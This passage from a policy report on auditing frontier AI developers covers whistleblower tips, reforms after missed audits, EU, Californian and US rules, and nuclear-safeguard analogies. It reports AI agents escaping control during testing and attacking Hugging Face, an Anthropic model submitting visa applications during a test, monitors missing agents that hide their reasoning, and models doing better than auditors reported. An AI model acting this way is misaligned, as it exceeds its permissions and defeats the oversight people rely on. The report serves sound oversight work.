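Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak could have acted in good faith and still done something the company thought was clearly forbidden. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

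The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI included METR in its November pilot, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives also asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, staff who saw a colleague lose his job after working with an evaluator may be more careful about what they tell the next one. SB 53 may not reassure them, because it does not clearly protect staff who report to METR. The letter asks OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. An audit contract could set such rules by listing what staff may tell auditors and naming someone who can settle doubtful cases the same day. It could also require the company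 to tell the auditors promptly if it dismisses or disciplines anyone who has been helping them.

### From a tip to a finding

Suppose an employee tells an auditor that a developer has been training a large model since August at a data centre that a subsidiary rents. The site isn't on the developer's list. The auditor could proceed in four steps.

1. **Record the tip.** The auditor writes down the date, the exact claim and how the employee knows. Someone who saw the job running is a better source than someone who heard about it at lunch. The auditor stores the employee's name separately, away from the company's systems.
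2. **Look for a second source.** A colleague who heard the story from the same employee doesn't count. The auditor finds a building permit and satellite images that show new cooling equipment in July. These confirm that the data centre exists, but not who is renting it or why.
3. **Put the claim to the company.** The auditor first requires the company to preserve all its job logs and billing records, then asks for every site that any subsidiary has rented since July. Asking only about this site might expose the employee, if few people know of it. The deadline should be short, since Iraq needed only three days to empty the barracks at Abu Ghraib.
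4. **Request access.** The company answers that the subsidiary runs a customer service chatbot there. The auditor asks for the site's job logs and the cloud company's bills, and interviews the staff who run it.

If the logs and bills match the company's answer, the auditor closes the case and records why. The company still left a site off its list, which is an error worth reporting, but it did not hide a training run. If the company refuses access, the auditor should report that it could not verify what the site was for, much as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea. The auditor should not claim that the company hid a run, because the evidence would not show that.

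A false accusation could drive away a developer's customers or help a rival, so the auditor should keep a tip confidential until the company has had a chance to reply. The auditor should also ask what the source stands to gain, and write down at the start what evidence would show that the tip is wrong. If a public accusation turns out to be false, the correction should be as prominent as the accusation. Employees deserve the same protection. For example, an auditor who hears that a manager hid a test result should let the manager respond before reporting it.

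Employees should not have to prove a claim before reporting it to the auditor. They see only part of what happens, and some honest tips will be wrong. The auditor can still consider weak tips, as long as it responds first by asking questions.

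## Changing the rules after an AI audit fails

After missing Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA first used the powers it already had, then asked governments for new ones. AI auditing has no equivalent body that could manage the whole process. When an AI audit misses something, the developer, a second auditor, a regulator and a legislature may each have to make some of the changes.

### Six steps from a miss to a reform

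1. **Decide that a miss occurred.** A developer or auditor with a reputation to protect may call a failed check bad luck. An audit contract can prevent this by listing events that start a review automatically, such as a break-in by an audited model, or a later test in which the model does far better than the auditor reported. Regulators need a clear list too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of one.
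2. **Bring in someone new to investigate.** The original auditor should hand over its notes and answer questions, but it has too much at stake to judge its own work. In late 2026 a developer can invite another auditor, the European Commission can appoint independent experts, and an American state's attorney general can demand documents.
3. **Publish the cause.** Other auditors may be using the same weak test or accepting the same narrow scope. The investigators can name the cause and still withhold details that would help an attacker. Their contract with the developer has to guarantee this, because incident reports to the state of California are confidential.
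4. **Use existing powers first.** The auditor may already have a right to records it never asked for, and a regulator may be able to act under a general law against misleading the public.
5. **Seek new powers for the rest.** Whoever proposes a new power should be able to explain how it would have exposed the problem. An auditor and a developer can amend their contract in days, while a legislature may need years.
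6. **Test the repaired check.** Someone other than the auditor plants known problems, such as 30 faked log entries, and counts how many the auditor finds. An auditor that missed one in ten would find all 30 only about 4% of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence of a lower miss rate. It is good evidence only for problems like the planted ones, and a real cheat may hide things better. Groups such as METR could run this test now, if the developer agreed.

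### What regulators can already do

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access or supplies false information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

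Outside experts can also prompt the Commission to act. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 people, set up on 1 June. If the panel formally warns that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, the Commission can use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

Article 2 limits these powers by exempting research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so the Commission might have had trouble investigating the incident that most needed investigation. The code of practice partly fills this gap, because companies that sign it promise to manage risks during development as well. But signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025.

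California's law, SB 53, relies more on what companies disclose. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them because they have most of the expertise, and the state checks their claims. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 gives no state official a routine right to inspect companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without required outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in egregious cases.

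In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two further laws. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to certify independent organisations that can test AI models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to be audited, according to CIO Dive, so for now the state is preparing a supply of auditors without guaranteeing them work.

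New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed on in December 2025 takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the usual 15 days under SB 53, and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

| Rules | Inspection | Enforcement | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
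| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal | Review of the code at least every two years |
| California's SB 53 | No routine inspections | Up to $1 million per violation | Yearly recommendations to the legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | No routine inspections; a new office receives reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Yearly reports by the new office |

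CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American and foreign laws often require developers to adopt a safety framework, publish it and assess their models' risks. Developers write these frameworks and assessments themselves, so the documents do little to help a regulator check whether a developer has left something out.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

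| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards that the government sets |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would change inspection the most. METR and Apollo Research work inside OpenAI on terms that OpenAI agreed to, and OpenAI can decline to invite them back, but it could not turn away a government evaluator. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Even that might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the models, so the evaluators would also need to monitor the company's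 own tests.

The sponsors' summary, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also lists civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators might not begin work until the middle of 2028.

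The government would also have to find AI evaluators. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban has about 100 inspectors. Paying 100 AI evaluators $500,000 each would cost about $40 million a year more than paying them inspectors' salaries. A national regulator could afford that, but civil service pay scales might not allow it.

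A strict testing law could be weak in practice if the agency has too few evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test every leading model before release, but would let developers go ahead if the center missed a deadline. Under such a rule, an understaffed agency would approve models by default. A safer rule would let the agency extend the deadline when the developer had caused the delay.

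Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A fixed number gives everyone an agreed threshold, as 8 kg of plutonium does in nuclear safeguards, but an inspector can weigh plutonium, while a regulator would have to predict deaths and defend the prediction against the company's lawyers. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so the government might have been unable to act on that warning under this rule.

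### What changed after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI made the first fixes itself. In a report of 26 August, it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. In October it announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

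The October change closes the gap METR found in training runs. It does not cover weaker models, which may still be able to misuse a shared system. A monitor may also miss bad behaviour, especially if an agent hides its reasoning. And OpenAI could narrow the policy again without anyone's permission. METR or another outside group would have to repeat the review to find out how much the new monitoring catches.

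Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California responded under general law. On 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored warning signs. It wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI left about two-thirds of the cases out of its public account.

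The suit also asks for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, about the value of the free computing that METR used to investigate a single incident. The court could count many more, such as one for each misleading statement. Even so, a court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine, because a judge can punish a company that ignores it. As a reform, the suit is limited because it binds only OpenAI, may take years, and will set no technical standard for other developers unless the court order is specific enough for them to copy.

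The White House chose a voluntary agreement, which six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to have safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to whom the others report. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

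The companies have since accepted deadlines of the end of December for hiring auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This order is awkward because the auditors may arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check. The government has also told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026). An Anthropic model prompted the task force's first action by submitting visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

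A coalition that includes ARI, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had already told the Senate in a letter that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. The groups asked for mandatory, independent audits against government-set standards (ARI, 2026). The accord meets part of that request by bringing in outside auditors, but each company still chooses its auditor and can withdraw.

### When a company refuses

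California Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these allegations yet, but they show how slow an investigation can be when officials must fight over each document. The EU has a better rule on paper, because the Commission can fine a company for refusing access without having to prove what the missing documents contain.

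A right of access can also fail because nobody dares to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members an unusually strong one. A government that suspects another member of cheating can request a short-notice *challenge inspection* of any place in that country. The accused government has no right to refuse, and the treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No government has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

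A country that requests an inspection is making a public accusation, and it takes most of the risk. It may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because someone moved the weapons before they arrived, the accuser looks malicious or foolish, and the Council may consider making it pay for the inspection. The accused country can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. The IAEA's special inspections have gone mostly unused for similar reasons.

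An AI audit contract could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose the contract lets the auditor examine any system if it suspects serious deception. An auditor that uses this clause is accusing its client of lying, and may lose the client even if it is right. Most auditors would wait for overwhelming evidence, which they could probably get only by using the clause.

Routine access avoids the problem because nobody has to accuse anyone. Under a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An AI auditor could draw systems at random from the developer's list. If the developer has 20 internal systems and the auditor examines four random ones each quarter, any given system has about a 59% chance of being examined within a year. For systems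 not on the list, the contract can name automatic triggers, such as unexplained computing above an agreed amount. The auditor then only has to report that the trigger was met.

### Who pays and oversees the auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, so the firm had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

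Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for their work, inspects samples of their audits, and can fine or ban them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board and approves its standards. The Act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

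Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit body for AI. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be well placed to investigate a failed audit because it would belong to neither the developer nor the original auditor. It could also compare failures at several companies, which individual auditors bound by confidentiality cannot do. No such body exists yet, and California's certification scheme, the closest equivalent, has until 2028 to start.

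Companies still pay their own auditors, a problem the PCAOB did not fix. Anthropic's draft bill would let AI developers do the same, as long as the payment did not depend on the audit's results. That condition is too weak, because American accountants already had rules against fees that depended on an audit's result when Andersen approved Enron's books. The pressure on Andersen came from wanting to keep Enron as a client. An AI auditor that earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years has $10 million at stake, even if each year's fee does not depend on the results.

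Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, all large developers could pay into a common fund, and the oversight body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. A developer could then no longer reward or punish an auditor with its next contract. The industry as a whole might still lobby for a smaller fund, so a law should set the contributions.

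An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but relied on OpenAI's computing power and model. A common fund could pay for computing power and the use of another company's model.

### The case against the IAEA as a model

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards, and a sceptic could reasonably object that the IAEA is a poor model for AI auditing. The agency deals with governments, which sign treaties, license every reactor and cannot move abroad, whereas AI developers are private companies that can restructure, shift work to another country and hire away the inspectors. The agency also knows what a violation is, because a state either reported its plutonium or did not. The same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberattacks, so an AI inspector has to judge whether an ability is dangerous, and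 experts may disagree. Arms control methods also last much longer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

Rivalry between states may be the hardest of these problems. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty they supported let them keep their own. An international AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, because their companies build the most advanced models. The IAEA has never had to verify that a superpower was not building a weapon, and even in Iran it cannot get back into the enrichment plants.

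This is largely right as an argument against an IAEA for AI. Even Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who want an AI treaty, would give the job to a new organisation rather than the IAEA. The new organisation would copy the chemical weapons inspectorate's dealings with industry and the continuous monitoring used to detect nuclear tests.

But an auditor can borrow a tool without the institution, and some of the 24 tools that Krawec assessed need no treaty. A contract or national law can require a developer to list its models, keep its logs and admit inspectors at random. These duties do not depend on how the newest model works, so they should go out of date more slowly than any particular test. Auditors can also avoid much of the dispute about what is dangerous by checking whether the developer's own statements are true. They can check, for example, a company's claim that it monitors all its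 training runs without first settling how risky those runs are.

This reply does not solve the problem of rival states. Even excellent audits of every American developer would reveal nothing about a Chinese one, and American developers will use that to argue for lighter rules.

### Reform at the pace of AI

Governments took about six years, from 1991 to 1997, to agree on the text of the Additional Protocol, even though conditions were unusually favourable. If AI undergoes a major change every 6 to 24 months, it would go through three to twelve such changes in that time. A rule that took six years to negotiate might regulate models no longer in use.

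Reform can be quicker. Congress passed Sarbanes–Oxley less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, the White House accord took about 11 weeks and OpenAI's wider monitoring about three months, but companies can abandon either. Binding measures have been slower. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House of Representatives, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

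According to the Carnegie report, acting too early can entrench policies that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed. Legislators could manage both risks by putting the lasting duties into law and leaving the details to an agency that can change them quickly. The law would require developers to keep records, admit inspectors and tell the truth. The agency would set how large a training run must be for the rules to apply, which tests to use and which events trigger a review. The IAEA's Board did something similar in 1992 when it moved up the deadlines for reporting new plants without rewriting the model agreement.

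The EU's code of practice follows this pattern, but several generations of models could come out between its two-yearly reviews. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. The EU and California could also require a review within, say, 60 days of any serious miss. The reviewers could leave the rule unchanged, but they would have to publish their reasons.
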